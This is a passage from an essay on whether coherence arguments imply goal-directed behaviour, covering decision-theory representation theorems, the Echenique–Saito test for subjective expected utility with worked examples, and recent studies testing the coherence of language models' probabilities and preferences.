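She also argues that an agent can look coherent without being so, because coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has. Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership, which adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. These choices would be coherent if the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it really wants the user to have a good membership and to keep his money, and it weighs these inconsistently from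 one choice to the next, it is failing by its own standards. That gives both the program and its makers a reason to change it. It may also lose out to more coherent competitors.

Grace guesses that such changes usually make an agent more goal-directed. If a creature has no settled preference about trading between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to develop a taste for a particular sequence of red and blue balls. A fixed rate helps it waste less and get more of what it already wanted. A creature that values red balls at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days has no such reason to change, because its preferences are consistent. Its owner might still want to change it if he valued a red ball at thirteen blue ones every day.

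Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. She notes that people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, so the pressure can't be overwhelming. The argument also may not apply to an agent with nothing inside it resembling a preference. Her claim is about how particular agents change, so we need evidence about those agents to assess it.

Yudkowsky's reply, that we wouldn't notice the lapses of a very capable agent, helps us predict the agent only if we also know what it wants. Someone who finds no mistakes in a grandmaster's play can predict that she will beat him, because he knows she is trying to win. If he didn't know the aim of the game, he could predict very little. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but suggests that an agent's behaviour will seem goal-directed if the expected-utility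 model is useful for predicting it. Usefulness for prediction is a much stronger condition than the existence of some utility function that fits the behaviour.

### Fitting, predicting and looking inside

Someone who describes an agent as an expected-utility maximiser may mean only that the formula fits its choices so far. They may also mean that the formula predicts its new choices, or that the agent has probabilities and utilities inside it and uses them to choose.

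Yudkowsky's hospital administrator illustrates the difference between these claims. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the administrator accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, with no options in between. His choices fit a price of $510,000 per life and a price of $590,000 equally well. He would reject an option that costs $550,000 per life at the first price but accept it at the second, so his record doesn't tell us what he would do. He may also have no price in mind, and may just rearrange his spending until he can't see how to save more lives.

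To support the claim that the choices fit, an observer needs a record of them and a way to check it for contradictions. To support the claim about new choices, he has to predict choices that he didn't use to work out the probabilities and utilities. He should also compare the formula with simpler rules, such as "she will do what she did yesterday", which may predict her choices just as well. To support the claim about what is inside the agent, he needs evidence of how the agent works. For example, a researcher might find something in a brain or program that tracks the probability of rain, alter it, and check whether every choice that depends on rain changes as the formula requires.

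Lyle Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000) explains why a good fit can't replace such evidence. Suppose we measure the cook's beliefs on a scale from 1 to 10 by multiplying each probability by nine and adding one. A good egg then scores 9.1 and a rotten one 1.9. These scores aren't probabilities, because they add up to 11, while an event that is certain scores only 10. But they explain his choices equally well if he multiplies each utility by the score of its state, adds the results, and subtracts the plain sum of the utilities.

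| Act | Utility if good (9.1) | Utility if rotten (1.9) | Weighted sum | Minus the plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | 100 | 0 | 910 | 810 |
| Break it into a saucer | 95 | 75 | 1,007 | 837 |
| Throw it away | 70 | 80 | 789 | 639 |

Each figure in the last column is nine times the act's expected utility, so the two always rank the acts the same way. We therefore can't tell from the cook's preferences whether his degrees of belief are probabilities or scores of this other kind. This problem is separate from the one about utilities that vary with the state, because here the utilities stay the same.

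In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg went further, arguing that these theorems can neither explain what degrees of belief and utilities are nor justify maximising expected utility. Most people violate the axioms, so the theorems assign them no probabilities or utilities, although they clearly have beliefs and desires. For someone who does obey the axioms, the theorems establish only that the person can be described as maximising expected utility.

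What is inside an agent can matter for prediction even when it has made no difference to anything the agent has done so far. Grace has a good example, in which two couples are sitting in two parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but the second will probably drive off once the couple has settled the argument. The example counts against the view that having a belief is nothing more than choosing in a way that fits it. On that view, the claim about what is inside the agent would add nothing to the other two.

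### Fixing the consequences in advance

Shah's construction works only if we can choose the consequences after seeing the behaviour. If an observer states beforehand what counts as the same consequence, such as a given sum of money, an agent's behaviour can fail to fit the expected-utility formula.

Savage's axioms are hard to test even then, because they cover every comparison an agent could face. Continuity conditions, such as P6, have no implications for a finite list of options. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) therefore recommends theorems about finite records of choices. For subjective expected utility, he uses a theorem from Federico Echenique and Kota Saito's *Savage in the Market* (2015).

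Suppose Hana can buy tickets that pay $1 each if it rains next Sunday, and others that pay $1 each if it stays dry. She buys tickets on two occasions and learns nothing about the weather in between. We treat the occasions as separate choices, only one of which will count.

| Occasion | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
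| First | 40 cents | 20 cents | 6 | 4 |
| Second | 20 cents | 40 cents | 20 | 30 |

On the first occasion she spends $3.20. She could have bought four rain tickets and six dry ones for $2.80, so if she maximises expected utility, she must think rain is more likely than dry weather. On the second occasion she spends $16, when thirty rain tickets and twenty dry ones would have cost $14. By the same reasoning, she must now think dry weather is more likely, so no single probability fits both choices.

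Echenique and Saito's condition covers records of any length. We list pairs of payoffs from the record, putting the larger payoff first in each pair. The list must be balanced, which means that each state appears as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones, and so does each occasion. For every pair, we divide the price of a ticket for the larger payoff's state by the price of one for the smaller payoff's state, using the prices on the occasions when the agent chose those payoffs. The choices fit subjective expected utility exactly when these ratios never multiply to more than 1, whichever balanced list we use. (The theorem assumes that each extra dollar is worth no more to the agent than the last.)

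For Hana, we can pair $6 with $4 on the first occasion and $30 with $20 on the second. Rain and dry weather each have the larger payoff once and the smaller payoff once. The price ratio is 40/20 = 2 in each pair, so the product of the two ratios is 4 and she fails the test.

Her choices do pass the economist Sydney Afriat's test, which checks only whether a buyer maximises some utility function over bundles of goods. At the first occasion's prices, her second purchase would have cost $14, far more than she spent, so choosing it later doesn't contradict her first choice. She could also be maximising expected utility with a utility function that depends on the weather. Perhaps the first few dollars matter more on a wet day, when she needs a taxi, and further dollars matter less. Echenique and Saito have a separate test for that case.

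Andrews also proposes a measure of how badly an agent fails. We multiply the larger payoff in every comparison by a number *e* between 0 and 1, and keep only the comparisons in which the reduced payoff is still larger. The score is the highest *e* that leaves no violation. Hana's score is 2/3, because multiplying by 2/3 reduces her $6 to $4 and her $30 to $20. An agent that passes the original test scores 1.

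The condition is necessary and sufficient, so if an agent's choices meet it, they fit the formula, and no further test of those same choices could show otherwise. But a short record of choices can easily meet the condition, and many different probabilities and utilities may fit that record, just as many prices fitted the administrator's choices.

### Tests on language models

Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more, and people can ask them thousands of questions cheaply. Andrews, who runs no experiments himself, reports that nobody seems to have tested language models for subjective expected utility with Echenique and Saito's condition or a related one. Researchers have instead tested the models' beliefs and preferences separately.

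For beliefs, Andrews suggests calculating the largest guaranteed profit, per dollar staked, that a bettor could make by betting against a model's stated probabilities. A model that gave a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails would lose 15 cents per dollar staked. He cites a study by Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths (2024) that found systematic incoherence in the probability judgements of several families of models. Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2025) measured similar inconsistencies in forecasts about logically related events, and found that they were substantial even in models that reasoned at length. More consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate.

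Tests of preferences over bundles of goods gave a more favourable result, at least in simple problems. Yiting Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced, to divide budgets in four domains: risk, time, food and generosity. They scored its choices by how far they would have to shrink the budgets to remove all contradictions. A score of 1 normally means no contradictions, and the model averaged above 0.997 in every domain, higher than people in comparable experiments. But the problems involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, which limited the chances for contradictions to appear. Andrews also cites a 2025 study by S. Wen in which models' choices were much less consistent when they were prompted to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert.

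Ala Tak and colleagues (2026) tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and found widespread violations, though models did substantially better when they reasoned for longer. The models also avoided unknown odds, as people do with Ellsberg's urn. Khurram Yamin and colleagues (2026) asked models for their probabilities and found that these didn't fully explain the models' decisions. This counts against treating a model's stated probability as the one that guides its choices, even if some other probability would fit them.

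*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, makes the best-known claim that language models are coherent. They repeatedly made models choose between short descriptions of outcomes, drawn from a list of 510. They found that a utility function could represent the choices, that the preferences were stable and transitive, and that larger models were more coherent. Andrews notes that the paper did not test whether a model's beliefs and preferences fit together in the way Savage's formula requires.

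Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They wanted to know whether the preferences would extend to new cases. Suppose a model would rather give a remote village a basic clinic than a library. It should then prefer a better clinic to the library. If it prefers the better clinic to the basic one but also prefers the library to the better clinic, its preferences form a cycle.

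Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from Mazeika's list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. The original and its six variants form a ladder with seven rungs. Human reviewers revised some of the ladders and GPT-5.5 checked the order of the rungs, which left 100 ladders. The researchers then asked models to choose between each rung and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. As the rungs improve, a model should never become less likely to choose them over the same statement. Each combination of ladder and statement is one test of this, so each model faces 3,000 tests. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 are the percentages of tests it passed.

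| Version of GPT-5.4 | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped every version, and the smallest version with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Mini beat the standard version in both conditions, which contradicts the claim that larger models are always more coherent. Even Mini with reasoning failed about 770 of its 3,000 tests.

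If a model's seven rates were all different and came in random order, it would pass only once in 5,040 attempts, so even Nano's 25.3% reflects a good deal of order. The test is also strict, because a single small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. A model may also fail without having a cycle. If it has a preferential gap between the clinic and the library, for example, it may pick the clinic one time and the library the next.

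In another respect, the test is lenient, because a model could pass it without having any preferences about clinics or libraries. The researchers presented each pair ten times in each order, so that a habit of choosing the first option wouldn't favour either outcome. A model that always chose the first option would therefore pick the ladder's outcome exactly half the time on every rung. Its rate would never fall, so it would pass all 3,000 tests. Ajayi and colleagues also measure the overall trend, partly to check whether the rungs affect the choices at all.

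Wording creates a similar problem. Andrews warns that a model may answer differently when a problem is reworded or its options are reordered. He would present each problem in several wordings and count contradictory answers as violations, which agrees with Savage's definition of an act. One could still represent such answers as expected-utility maximisation by saying that the model cares about the wording, but that repeats Shah's trick. Andrews would compare answers only within a single role, such as a weather forecaster's, because it isn't clear that a model should give consistent answers when it plays different characters. An observer then has to decide whether he is testing the model or one of its characters.

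Andrews suggests also using his measures in training, by penalising a model whenever its answers conflict. This would be one of the pressures that Grace described, with the model's makers doing the reforming. It could give us a reason to expect coherent answers to problems like those in the training, but not any particular probabilities or utilities, since, as Andrews says, a model could satisfy every axiom and have terrible ones.

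### From single answers to long tasks

In the experiments by Mazeika and colleagues and by Ajayi and colleagues, models make separate choices between short statements. Ajayi and colleagues test whether utilities fitted to 80% of the pairs predict the choices on the other 20%, but all the pairs come from the same lists. Predicting those choices requires much less extrapolation than predicting what a model will do while it spends days writing a program.

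In a long task, the model has to predict what each step will lead to instead of being given the consequences, and it may be wrong. Its later choices may also depend on what it has already done. Preferences between statements might have little influence on these predictions and choices. A model that contradicts itself about clinics and libraries could still pursue a programming task steadily, because its instructions specify the goal, while one with consistent answers could lose track of what it was doing.

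A direct test would again have to fix the consequences in advance. Researchers could vary the cost of repairs across many similar tasks and record how many of a program's faults a model repairs and how much it spends on computing. Suppose the model pays $10 to repair a minor fault in one task but leaves an equally minor fault in another, where the repair would cost $5. If it cares only about faults and money, it could have repaired as many faults for $5 less by repairing the second fault instead, so its choices are dominated in the same way as Alice's trades of apples and oranges.
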